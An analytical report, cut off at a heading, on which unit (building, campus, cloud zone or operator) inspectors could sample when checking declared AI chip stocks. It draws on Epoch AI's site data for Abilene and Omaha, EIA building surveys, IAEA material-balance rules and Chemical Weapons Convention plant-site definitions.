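# Choosing the primary sampling unit for inspecting AI data centers: buildings, campuses, cloud zones, operators or training clusters

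## What inspectors would sample, and how AI computing sites are organized

Researchers have proposed checking compliance with limits on artificial intelligence by counting the hardware that runs it. Large AI systems run on specialized processors, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPUs, which companies install by the thousands in data centers. A state or company would file a declaration of which AI chips it holds and where, and inspectors would check whether the chips are there. No AI agreement in force provides for inspecting a sample of sites this way, so designers must draw on research proposals, export-control practice and older arms-control treaties.

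The closest working model is the on-site check of exported chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the steps for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls. The company first hands over its export license, an inventory with serial numbers and a map of its racks. Inspectors then visit, read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, and compare them with the company's records and the serial numbers BIS holds. They also have to test whether the machines work. A 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro alleges a scheme to stage dummy servers, with serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as effective, but so labor-intensive and costly that they would reserve them for high-risk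 exports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that authorities could deploy physical inspection today, but that it scales badly and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors will therefore see only some places. If they choose those places at random from a complete list, they can use their findings to estimate what they would have found at the places they skipped. They can't calculate such an estimate if they choose places on suspicion. Both kinds of visit are useful, but before choosing at random, inspectors must decide what counts as one place. It could be a building, a campus of several buildings, a cloud provider's availability zone, a company with all its sites, or a cluster of chips that trains one model.

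### The terms of a two-stage sample

Inspectors draw their sample from a list called the sampling frame. The units they draw first are the primary sampling units, and at every later stage they sample only within the units already drawn. At a data center, the second-stage unit would usually be a rack or a single chip.

Suppose a sampling frame lists 100 campuses and inspectors draw ten. At one of the ten, which houses 400,000 chips, they read 500 serial numbers. Before the draw, each chip on that campus had a one-in-ten chance that its campus would be drawn and, if it was, a one-in-800 chance that inspectors would read its serial number, or one in 8,000 overall. After the draw, chips on the other 90 campuses have no chance of being inspected.

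Sampling places first is practical because most of the expense of an inspection is in getting a team into a site, and reading another hundred labels once inside costs little. Inspectors could in principle skip this stage and draw serial numbers straight from a national register, but 500 numbers drawn from a stock of several million would be spread over a great many sites, with only a handful of labels to read at each.

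Inspection involves three units that are easy to confuse: the unit that inspectors draw, the unit that reports, and the unit about which somebody wants a conclusion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes a scheme in which organizations that own or use large amounts of AI computing power report, and the conclusion concerns whether all large-scale use complies with the rules. Inspectors under such a scheme might still draw buildings. A shortfall of 2,000 chips in one building would then describe only that building. To estimate the company's total shortfall, inspectors need a sampling frame that lists its other buildings and a known chance of drawing each one. To estimate the shortfall for a country, they need the same for every company in it.

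### What a usable unit has to satisfy

The requirements come from general sampling practice, and applying them to AI chips is an inference.

Inspectors must be able to list the unit, find it and enter it. A building has an address and an entrance. A company is easy to list but has no single entrance, and a training cluster may have a dozen in different states. Whichever unit inspectors choose, their list will cover only sites that have been declared or discovered, and a site missing from it has no chance of being visited. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a country could probably hide one.

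The units must not overlap, and together they must cover everything. If inspectors draw unit *i* with probability *pᵢ* and count *yᵢ* chips there, they estimate the total stock by adding up *yᵢ/pᵢ* over the units they visited. With ten draws from 100 campuses, *pᵢ* is one tenth, so each count is multiplied by ten. If one campus is listed twice, under the names of two companies, its chance of a visit rises from 10 percent to about 19 percent. Each entry's count is still multiplied by ten, so the campus's chips are counted twice on average, and an honest party would appear to hold more chips than it declared.

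The unit also has to stay the same between the declaration and the visit. If a company declares one hall in March and fills a second before inspectors visit in June, they will find undeclared chips and cannot tell from the count alone whether anyone lied.

Last, inspectors need to know each unit's size, at least roughly, so that they can give large sites a higher chance of a visit than small ones. The sizes need not be exact, because dividing by *pᵢ* keeps the estimate of the total unbiased whatever probabilities the inspectors choose, as long as they know them and none is zero. But a party with something to hide has a motive to understate a site's size, since doing so lowers the chance of a visit.

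### From the chip to the region

Computing hardware comes in nested physical units. Most of them can be seen at a well-documented data center campus in Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate building program. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* is a running record of the campus by a research organization that estimates the capacity of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements.

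The chip is the smallest unit, and people count chips in different ways. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, and its GB200 NVL72 system contains 36 superchips, or 72 B200s. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, industry sources who write of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. A declaration that doesn't specify whether it counts superchips or B200s could be off by a factor of two.

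Chips sit in servers, and servers sit in racks. An NVL72 rack works as one server, so there the two levels coincide. Racks stand in data halls, the large rooms inside a building. A Texas state filing that Epoch AI links to Abilene's second building lists four data halls. Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth buildings together hold 100,800 chips, or 50,400 per building, which would fill 700 racks of 72. If each building has four equal halls, a hall holds about 12,600 chips, more than twice as many as the 5,000-chip site that Scher and Thiergart worry about.

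The campus has eight such buildings. If the last four match the others, it contains about 403,000 physical chips. Epoch's headline figure of 1,019,000 H100-equivalents is larger because each of these newer chips has about two and a half times the capacity of an H100. Inspectors reading labels would count physical chips, so a declaration in H100-equivalents is useful to them only if it also gives the chip types.

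Above the campus level, cloud providers group data centers into regions and availability zones. A region is a geographic area, and an availability zone is a separately powered part of a region, made up of one or more data centers. Inspectors have to ask the provider for a zone's boundaries because they can't see them as they can a building's. Epoch's database has fields for each site's street address and country, but not for its zone or region.

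The buildings at Abilene opened in stages, and the strength of the evidence varies from stage to stage:

| Epoch AI's date | Buildings in operation | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Main basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 | 127,000 | Satellite image and developer's announcement |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 | 255,000 | State building filing, consistent with satellite images |
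| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 | 509,000 | Inference from an Oracle post and images |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 | 764,000 | Statement on Oracle's earnings call |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 | 1,019,000 | Extrapolation from the pace of earlier buildings |

A sampling frame of campuses would have had one entry for Abilene throughout, even though what that entry covered grew eightfold in a little over 13 months. A frame of buildings would have needed four revisions, but each finished building's entry would have stayed about the same size.

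Even the number of working buildings was uncertain for part of 2026. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that on 22 April its analysts cut their count back to two buildings after Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running. They had previously dated the next increase in capacity to 1 April, and they then moved the third and fourth buildings to late May. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reports that a June press release from the developer still described those two buildings as offline. Cleanview is a market-data firm and Epoch was working without access to the site, so neither had the information a declaring company would have. The count also depends on definitions. Chips may sit in a building for weeks before it counts as "operational", and a declaration would have to specify whether chips count from delivery, installation or first use. Plans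 change too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, so a sampling frame that included planned buildings would have contained entries that OpenAI never took up.

When nobody outside the company knows a site's chip count, power is the usual measure of size, but it can mean either IT power or total facility power. IT power feeds the servers, storage and network equipment, and is 103 MW per building at Abilene. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and other overheads. Epoch AI had six sources for that figure, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. (Its database has a slightly different figure of 288 MW for two buildings, or 144 MW each.) Eight buildings at 147 MW come to about 1,200 MW, compared with 824 MW of IT power for the same chips. If one company declared IT power and another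 declared total facility power, a draw weighted by size would favor the second company's sites by more than 40 percent only because it used a different measure. Where Epoch has to estimate IT power from cooling equipment, its additional analysis suggests that about 80 percent of estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to weight a draw, but much too coarse to show that 2,000 chips are missing.

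### Landlords, chip owners and users

A second hierarchy, alongside the physical one, describes who controls what. The landlord owns the land or the building. The facility operator keeps the power and cooling running. The chip owner has title to the hardware, and a cloud provider sells computing time on it. A tenant rents space, machines or computing time in a facility that another company runs, and the end user is whoever runs computations on the chips.

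At Abilene, at least four companies fill these roles. Lancium owns the campus, according to the trade directory Baxtel. Crusoe built the eight buildings there and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI. Epoch AI likewise records Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. This makes the word "operator" ambiguous. Cleanview lists Crusoe as "developer / operator", which is right for the buildings, but Oracle operates the computing equipment. "Tenant" is also ambiguous, since Oracle rents buildings from Crusoe and OpenAI rents computing capacity from Oracle.

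Inspectors would need something different from each company. Crusoe or Lancium presumably controls access to the site. Oracle, as owner, should have the chips' serial numbers. OpenAI knows what the chips are doing, which matters if the agreement limits training as well as possession. If an agreement placed duties on only one of these companies, inspectors would have to rely on the others to cooperate voluntarily.

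It also matters who has to file. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which "AI chip owners / data center operators" report chips and their locations, so either Oracle or Crusoe could file for Abilene. Baker and colleagues would have organizations declare the large clusters they own and those they use, so Oracle and OpenAI would both declare Abilene. This suits their purpose because two accounts of the same chips can expose a false one. But a sampling frame made from the combined filings would list Abilene twice, with the effect on the estimate already described. Whoever compiled the frame would first have to match the entries by address or serial number.

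Outsiders know less about who controls a site than about where it is. Epoch AI gives a country for all 96 sites in its database and a street address for 82, but names a chip owner for 86 and a user for only 71, some of them marked as likely or speculative. Rental deals between AI companies and cloud providers are often secret. Abilene is an easy case, with one recorded owner and one recorded user for the whole campus. In a colocation building, where many customers rent space for their own machines, a single hall might contain chips belonging to several owners.

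### How the verification proposals treat inspection

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly send inspectors to data centers. How the inspectors would choose among data centers gets much less attention.

Scher and Thiergart come closest to a sampling plan. In the version they consider feasible today, countries report the data centers that house AI chips, count the chips and keep a registry up to date. Inspectors then visit the reported centers to confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present. Taken literally, this means inspectors visit every reported center and sample only the chips, so there is no need to choose a primary sampling unit. Scher and Thiergart define a data center as "the buildings, or parts of buildings" that mainly house computer systems, which is enough to explain where chips are. But a sampling frame built on that definition would list whole buildings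 alongside rented halls, and an inspector could not tell whether a building with three tenants was one entry or three.

They also argue, in an appendix, against organizing verification around data centers at all, because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. For example, 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each could do the work of one with 100,000, and they think a determined state would pay for the split even if it cost 30 percent more. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI, so inspectors working from a list of all data centers would mostly visit places with nothing to count. Chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, and a regulator could follow them from there. This is a strong argument for keeping the register by chip. Inspectors still need a primary unit, though, because they must travel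 to a chip to see it, and the same authors expect physical inspections to be part of the system.

Baker and colleagues distinguish a cluster, which is computing equipment, from a data center, which is the facility that hosts one or more clusters. Scher and Thiergart's definition does not make this distinction. Baker and colleagues call a cluster large-scale if it has the power of thousands of high-end chips, even when the chips are in many locations, provided that one entity controls them. This definition sets the scope of the rules. The random sampling they propose for hardware locations is again of chips, and verifiers would check where the sampled chips are and who owns them, from manufacture to destruction.

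The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) avoids the problem by requiring parties to accept continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared installations, which it abbreviates as CCCs. Inspectors would not need to sample sites, but the treaty body would still have to know where one installation ends and the next begins.

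Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre drew on a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties for *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* They recommend remote monitoring as the main layer, using power-grid data, chip exports and cloud traffic patterns. On-site inspection would be secondary, taking place after an anomaly, at a state's request, or as "routine visits to top-tier facilities". They don't define a facility or say what puts one in the top tier, and limiting routine visits to that tier would leave other facilities with no chance of receiving one.

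By their figures, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. An AI inspectorate with the same workload might have far fewer sites to cover, or far more. Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring could stay limited to the world's 50 largest data centers if technology develops favorably. If governments instead registered every data center drawing more than 1 MW, enough for about 1,000 H100s, the list would have thousands or tens of thousands of entries. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the more demanding assumption that training across scattered sites will lose little efficiency, and conclude that verification must reach small data centers as well as large ones.

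## Sampling individual buildings

A building is enclosed by walls, and inspectors can count its doors. It usually shows up in satellite images, and one team could check everything inside it in one visit. If each rack took one inspector five minutes, a team of six could check the roughly 700 racks in an Abilene building in about ten hours. The whole campus would take the same team eight such days. The real time would depend on how much testing the agreement requires.

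Buildings also differ less in size than campuses do. Those at Abilene all have about the same IT power, while the campus grows with each one that opens. When all the units on a list are about the same size, inspectors can give each one the same chance of a visit, and they don't have to rely on sizes declared by the party they are checking. Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, is just as regular in power but not in computing capacity, as the figures in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* show when divided up by building:

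| Building | In operation from | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 | 401,000 |

Epoch AI expects Google to fill the fifth building with newer chips, which would give it ten times the computing capacity of the first on the same power. The last two rows are guesses based on cleared land, but the capacities in the first three already differ by a factor of almost three. If an agreement limits computing capacity, inspectors would have to weight even these matching buildings by the type of chip inside.

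### A boundary that inspectors can close

Nuclear inspectors have long had to decide where to draw boundaries around what they count. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) model text for agreements with states, divides the places that hold nuclear material into "material balance areas". Under paragraph 110, an area qualifies if the quantity of material in every transfer in or out can be measured and the stock inside can be established, when necessary, by specified procedures.

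With both, inspectors can do the accounts. They start from the last physical count *P₀*, add receipts *R*, subtract shipments *S*, and compare the result with a new physical count *P₁*. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

*MUF = (P₀ + R − S) − P₁*

Suppose a building held 50,400 chips at the last count, then received 1,440 and shipped out 720. Its books should show 51,120, so if inspectors count 50,620, 500 chips are missing. With nuclear material, a small difference may be only measurement error, so the IAEA has to give limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for. Chips come in whole numbers and carry serial numbers, so if the operator is honest, a full count should match the books except for clerical mistakes.

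The IAEA draws a separate conclusion for each area, and a chip inspectorate could do the same for each building. However, INFCIRC/153 uses these areas for accounting, and treating them as sampling units is an inference from that document.

A data hall easily meets the second condition. At Abilene it would hold only a quarter of a building's chips, so it is quick to count. Transfers are harder to track, because staff can wheel a rack between halls along an internal corridor, and inspectors would need a camera or a seal on every interior door to detect this. A hall that one customer has locked off for its own machines is easier to treat separately. Similarly, INFCIRC/153 lets a state ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information.

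Transfers are easier to track when the sampling unit is a building, because everything that enters or leaves has to cross the outer wall. Racks come in through a loading dock, where a camera can record them. Watching the dock alone would not be enough, because somebody could carry a single server out through a staff door, but a building has far fewer outside doors to monitor than inside ones.

A group of buildings can also count as one area. The IAEA may combine several areas at one facility, or at distinct sites, when it decides that this is consistent with its verification requirements. If inspectors treated a fenced campus as one area, chips moved to the building next door would remain in the same inventory. The count would take longer, though, and inspectors could trace a shortfall only to the campus as a whole.

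So the nuclear test rules out most halls but doesn't decide between a building and a campus. One of the IAEA's criteria for drawing the areas relates their size to how accurately inspectors can establish the balance, which is a reason to keep areas small when measurements are imprecise. This weakens the case for small units here, because inspectors with enough time can count serial-numbered chips as exactly in eight buildings as in one. The better reason to prefer a building is that a team can finish the count before many chips have moved.

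### When one building held a whole cluster

Another argument for sampling buildings used to be that one building could contain everything a company used to train a model. Chips in a training cluster exchange results constantly, so engineers want them close together on short, fast links. *Alibaba HPN*, a paper for the 2024 SIGCOMM networking conference, describes a network of this kind. It connected about 15,000 GPUs, which was about as many as one of Alibaba's buildings could power. An inspector who visited such a building would have seen the whole cluster.

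Buildings have grown since then, but the largest projects have grown faster. An Abilene building holds more than three times as many chips as Alibaba's but is only one-eighth of its campus, and developers now train models across several buildings. A visit to one building can still establish how many chips are there, but it can no longer be expected to cover a whole training system.

### What happened when a statistical agency sampled buildings

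The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has sampled buildings since 1979 for its Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey (CBECS). EIA's *FAQs for CBECS* define a building as a structure that is totally enclosed by walls from the foundation to the roof, has more than 1,000 square feet of floor space, and is ready for people to occupy. EIA samples buildings individually even when they share a campus, such as a hospital or university.

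EIA's *How Were Buildings Selected for the 2012 CBECS?* (2012) explains that the agency had no complete list of American commercial buildings to draw from, so the survey's primary sampling units were counties or groups of counties rather than buildings. For the 2003 survey, whose design the 2012 survey built on, EIA divided the country into 687 of these units and drew 108. It divided those into 7,031 smaller segments and drew 511. Staff then walked or drove through the segments and listed every commercial building they saw, more than 140,000 in all. EIA added separate lists of large buildings to sample them at a higher rate, and removed duplicates so that no building had two chances of selection. An AI inspectorate with a full set of declarations could draw buildings at the first stage instead.

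Some of EIA's entries appeared to be single buildings but turned out to be several. According to *Appendix A. Sample Design*, interviewers for the 1992 survey included every building at a selected site if they found two or three, and EIA drew a subsample if there were four or more. Under this rule, inspectors would include all three of Google's working buildings in Omaha but might draw two of the eight at Abilene. If Abilene's entry had a one-in-ten chance of selection, each building there would have a one-in-40 chance. Inspectors would know that probability, so they could still estimate the total.

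The problem persisted in the 2018 survey. EIA's *How We Collected Data Using the 2018 CBECS Buildings Survey* (2023) reports that some "single" buildings were more than one, some extended beyond the boundaries on EIA's list, and interviewers could not find others. Interviewers therefore began with a screening visit to determine the building's boundaries by observation before questioning anyone. The average interview took 46 minutes, but obtaining it took just over 16 hours, including preparation, travel and reminders.

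The 2007 survey failed because EIA sampled from a flawed list of buildings. The agency had used a cheaper, experimental method to add new construction to the 2003 list, and later found that the buildings it sampled from the updated list did not represent the commercial stock. The survey did not meet EIA's quality standards, and the agency could publish results only for large hospitals, which it had sampled from other, well-established lists. AI data centers are a much newer stock than offices and shops, so an inspectorate that was slow to add new buildings to its list would miss a larger share of the data centers.

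EIA also had trouble collecting data from the data centers it sampled. *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) describes a sample of 50 data center buildings, which EIA selected from a list made by CoStar, a commercial property-data company. Only 26 percent, or about 13 buildings, responded, and many of those left questions unanswered. Security rules at the sites also hindered the interviewers. EIA concluded that it could not publish statistics on data centers as a separate building type without a high-quality list and the industry's cooperation.

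An agreement with inspection rights would address the cooperation problem more directly than a voluntary survey can. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT sent data center projects a survey of more than 250 questions as part of an audit that the governor ordered. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 percent responded. The comparison with the voluntary survey is rough, because the two differed in more than legal backing. Far fewer companies were willing to make their answers public. ERCOT asked the more than 400 projects whether it could publish their individual answers, including GPS coordinates, and only six had indicated by early December 2026 that they were open to it. ERCOT then offered to publish only each project's county. Companies may accept a confidential list of buildings even if they would oppose a public one, and INFCIRC/153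 already requires the IAEA to protect commercial secrets that it learns through inspections.

### How EIA now defines a data center

EIA studied data centers again in 2026, with three voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. In March, EIA (2026) said it had identified 196 companies and would ask each to report on at least one data center in its region. The agency therefore contacted companies but collected data by site. Inspectors could not let a company choose which site to report on, because a company with chips missing from one site would offer another.

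The pilots also stopped requiring the unit to be a whole building. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) defined a data center facility as "dedicated buildings or delineated portions" that primarily house servers and related equipment, including the power, cooling and network systems that support them. EIA planned a second round in at least three more states, followed by a mandatory national survey.

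On 27 November 2026, the EIA proposed that survey, Form EIA-872, for data centers with a design capacity of 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) gives the number of filers as about 1,400. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), the proposed unit can be a standalone building or a clearly marked-off area, and a campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, so the definition may change.

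A mixed unit like this causes few problems in a survey meant to cover every facility above the threshold, as long as nobody reports the same electricity twice. As a sampling frame, it would have the same weakness as Scher and Thiergart's definition, because a rented hall and an eight-building campus could each be one entry. An inspectorate that used EIA's list would first have to split the campuses into buildings and decide how to treat the rented halls.

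### Where one building ends

Two data halls may be in separate structures joined by an enclosed corridor, or several structures may share one cooling plant and one substation. In such cases, one could fairly object that "building" is no clearer a unit than "campus". CBECS interviewers, who had a definition and visited the structures in person, still found that some entries were wrong.

What counts as one building depends on what the inspectors are measuring. EIA measures energy use, so it makes sense for its new form to group buildings that share power and cooling. The choice varies even within energy statistics. EIA notes that a college campus may be a single customer to a utility but is surveyed building by building in CBECS. Inspectors tracking chips need to know where a rack can be moved. On the IAEA's logic, two structures joined by a corridor wide enough for a rack should count as one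 building unless somebody monitors the corridor. Structures that share only pipes and cables can count as separate buildings, because chips can't be moved between them that way. This rule would settle most cases, but somebody would have to check the doors before the list of buildings is final.

Deciding when to add a building to the list causes more trouble. CBECS leaves out buildings that are under construction. That is reasonable for a survey of energy use, but in an inspection scheme it would let someone hide chips in an unfinished building. At Omaha, the third building had all its backup generators in place, though not fully installed, by October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it began operating only at the end of June 2026, because little construction work remained in mid-May. During those eight months, an outsider could not have been sure whether the building was empty. If only "operational"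 buildings were listed, inspectors would have had no right to check through a random visit.

INFCIRC/153 has a better rule. States must give the IAEA design information on a new facility as early as possible before nuclear material enters it, and must report relevant modifications far enough in advance for the agency to adjust its procedures. Under a similar rule for chips, a building would join the list before its first rack arrived, with a declared stock of zero. Inspectors would visit some empty halls, but confirming that a finished hall is empty is useful. CBECS also excludes buildings on military bases with restricted public access. If an AI agreement copied this exclusion, inspectors would never visit data centers on those bases, however large they were.

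### Finding buildings from above

The list of buildings will start from declarations, and satellite images are the obvious way for inspectors to check that nobody has left a building off. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators along its side, and a substation nearby. When its analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found buildings on a large area of cleared land, and confirmed the match by comparing them with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

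Some buildings lack the most useful of these features. The standard Amazon Web Services data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. A search that relied on cooling equipment would miss it, and would therefore systematically undercount companies that use this design. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips draw more power in less space. That may make future buildings easier to identify, but not existing ones, and a state that wanted to hide chips could pack them less densely to avoid visible cooling equipment.

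Three methods can partly remedy this. The Madison County case suggests that analysts can recognize a company's standard building by its shape once they know one example. In the United States, generators usually need an air-quality permit, and the application often includes the number of buildings planned. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether a building is running. These methods work best on companies that repeat their designs and don't conceal their construction, and permit documents are much harder to obtain in some countries.

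Existing lists of data centers are incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Part of the gap is deliberate, since Epoch gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, but it also acknowledges that it may miss many data centers under 100 MW. WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia's data centers use* (2026) reports that Harvard researchers used satellite images and industry research to list 403 very large US data centers, 142 of them in Virginia. EIA expects more than three times that many filers at its 1 MW threshold. The two counts use different definitions, and much of the difference probably consists of small sites that have little to do with AI, but it could easily include a building with 5,000 H100s.

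Inspectors could measure the gap using an approach suggested by CBECS. They would draw a random set of counties or grid squares, search each one thoroughly using images, permits and power records, and compare the results with the declared list. If they found 50 AI buildings and 45 were on the list, they would estimate that declarations cover about 90 percent of the buildings such a search can find. Buildings the search could not recognize would be missing from both counts.

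## Sampling whole campuses

Most of the difficulty in keeping a list of buildings comes from deciding where each building ends and adding new ones on time. Inspectors could avoid much of this difficulty by sampling whole campuses. Two halls joined by a corridor are on the same campus whether they count as one building or two, and a ninth building at Abilene would not need a new entry.

A mistake about when a building opened would not change which campuses are on the list. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the launch post for its database, describes the first two Abilene buildings in a caption as probably fully operational on 26 September 2025. Epoch now counts only one building as operational on that date and puts the second in late December. This correction removes the second building from a list of buildings for three months, but in a list of campuses it changes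 only Abilene's recorded size.

Sampling whole campuses also reduces confusion when chips move between buildings. Suppose Oracle moved ten racks, or 720 chips, from the second Abilene building to the fifth after filing its declaration. Inspectors who had sampled only the second building would find it 720 chips short, though none had left the site. The campus total would be unchanged, just as transfers between material balance areas don't change the total when the IAEA combines those areas into one.

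Inspectors can also check a campus's total power use. Epoch AI used satellite images to identify the substations and gas turbines that supply the Abilene campus. Meters at those points would show roughly how much power all eight buildings draw together, and inspectors could compare that total with what the declared chips should need. Checking a single building this way would require a meter inside the operator's own network. This rough comparison would miss a small discrepancy, but it might reveal a building full of undeclared chips.

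A campus is also visible before it has any buildings, because builders clear the land first and the cleared ground is usually easy to see in satellite images. Epoch AI's analysts traced the edge of this ground to measure the land area of three campuses. Among the sites in Epoch AI's 2025 launch post, the time from the start of construction to 1,000 MW of total facility power ranged from one year to 3.6 years. An inspectorate that listed campuses when the land was cleared would therefore have time to prepare before they reached that size, although the first chips could arrive much sooner.

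Sampling whole campuses depends on a definition of "campus" that still works when several companies share a site. Chemical weapons inspectors have had to use such a definition.

### Plant sites, plants and units

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and allows inspectors to check that the civilian chemical industry isn't making them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines three levels of industrial facility, each inside the next:

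- A unit is the combination of equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical.
- A plant is "a relatively self-contained area, structure or building" that contains one or more units, along with whatever directly serves them, such as a control laboratory.
- A plant site is the "local integration of one or more plants" under one operational control. It includes common infrastructure such as offices, repair shops, utilities and warehouses.

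For AI data centers, a rack would roughly correspond to a unit, a building to a plant and a campus to a plant site. This parallel is an inference, because the treaty was written with chemicals in mind.

States declare their chemical industry mainly by plant site, and inspectors check it the same way. The UK government tells companies to cover a single site in each declaration on its *Chemical Weapons Convention* form for organic chemicals. According to its guidance for industry (UK government, 2016), inspections aim to verify that the plant site's declaration is accurate, and most, though not all, declared industrial facilities are eligible for inspection by the OPCW. So the treaty already produces something close to a list of campuses that an inspectorate can choose from.

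The choice of unit also affects who has to make a declaration. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) puts the trigger for most organic chemicals that are not on the treaty's special lists at 200 tonnes a year across the whole plant site. For those containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the trigger is more than 30 tonnes of one chemical at a single plant. Chip rules would require the same choice. If the reporting threshold were 5,000 H100s, a company with six buildings of 1,000 each on one campus would have to report if the threshold applied to the campus, but not if it applied to each building. A campus-wide threshold is much harder to evade by spreading chips out.

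The treaty's rules on access are a less promising model. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a Bureau of Industry and Security bulletin for American companies, inspectors have unimpeded access to the whole of a declared plant for chemicals on the second and third of the treaty's three lists. Elsewhere on the site, they can enter only to clear up a specific ambiguity, and the company can limit what they see. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention describes the right more broadly, as unimpeded access to the plant site, subject to the inspection mandate and any agreement covering the facility.

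If a chip agreement followed the American reading, inspectors would select a campus but could freely enter only the buildings where the company had declared AI chips. Undeclared chips are more likely to be in the other buildings, so inspectors would need the right to look inside any campus building with enough space and power for racks.

### Chemical parks with several companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security considers "operational control" the most important part of the plant site definition. The treaty has no criteria for it, so the bureau offers its own, under which the operator is probably whoever is responsible for the budget, profits and costs, production planning and decisions, even if someone else owns the plant. To draw the boundary, a company starts with the plant it has to declare and goes up its organization chart until it reaches that level of responsibility. It then adds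 every other plant in the same place that answers to the same people, including plants that make nothing declarable, and finally the infrastructure that serves any of them.

A plant site defined this way may be smaller than the area inside the fence. It excludes a tenant that runs its own business and a sister company that supplies its neighbors only under contract. A plant across town is also separate, even if it has the same owner and receives chemicals from the site by truck. A chemical park shared by five independent companies would therefore contain up to five plant sites. Inspectors visiting one of them would still see some of the rest of the park, because the bureau tells companies on large complexes to prepare a tour of the entire complex, including shared workshops and warehouses.

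German authorities met the same difficulty in accident-safety law. *Safety responsibility in establishments subject to the major accidents legislation* (2002), from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, describes how sites that once had a single operator increasingly had separate companies for the land, the infrastructure and the production plants. According to another Umweltbundesamt summary, even the rules on coordination within a park apply to each operator, although operators can voluntarily work together more closely than the law requires. This is a second example, unrelated to weapons inspection, of a regulator keeping responsibility with each operator, in a field where one company's accident can easily harm its neighbors.

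At Abilene, the American criteria point to Oracle, which runs the computing equipment, rather than to Lancium or Crusoe. One could argue for OpenAI, since it decides what the chips do, but the boundary would be the same because both companies' roles extend to all eight buildings. If a third company moved into the expansion that OpenAI gave up, its buildings would be a second plant site on the American reading, even if they stood behind the same fence.

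If parks are divided by operator, two plant sites in one park could presumably both include the same warehouse, because the bureau includes common infrastructure in a plant site even if another company controls it. A warehouse at an AI data center may hold new or spare hardware awaiting installation. To avoid counting that hardware twice, a chip inspectorate would have to assign every storage building to exactly one campus.

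A campus can also combine AI buildings with buildings full of ordinary cloud servers. The equivalent under the treaty is a plant site containing plants covered by different parts of the treaty, which the OPCW says the state must declare under every part that applies. The bureau says a company cannot separate the plants into different sites if they are under the same operational control. Under a similar rule, a cloud provider could not leave its "non-AI" buildings out of a campus's entry.

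Companies have a reason to prefer large units. The bureau warns that dividing a complex with four business groups into 20 plant sites would be hard to justify, and that each site might be inspected separately. It also says that a favorable report on a plant site covering more activities can reduce the chance of a return visit.

An inspectorate should be wary of companies merging the sites they list, because this would lower their risk of being caught unless inspectors stayed longer at larger sites. Suppose every listed site has a one-in-ten chance of a visit and a company has chips missing from one building. The chance that inspectors go to the site containing that building is one in ten whether the company lists one site or 20. But if every visit lasts two days, inspectors can check everything on a small site and only a fraction of a large one, so they are more likely to miss the building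 if it is part of a large site.

### How nuclear inspectors define a site

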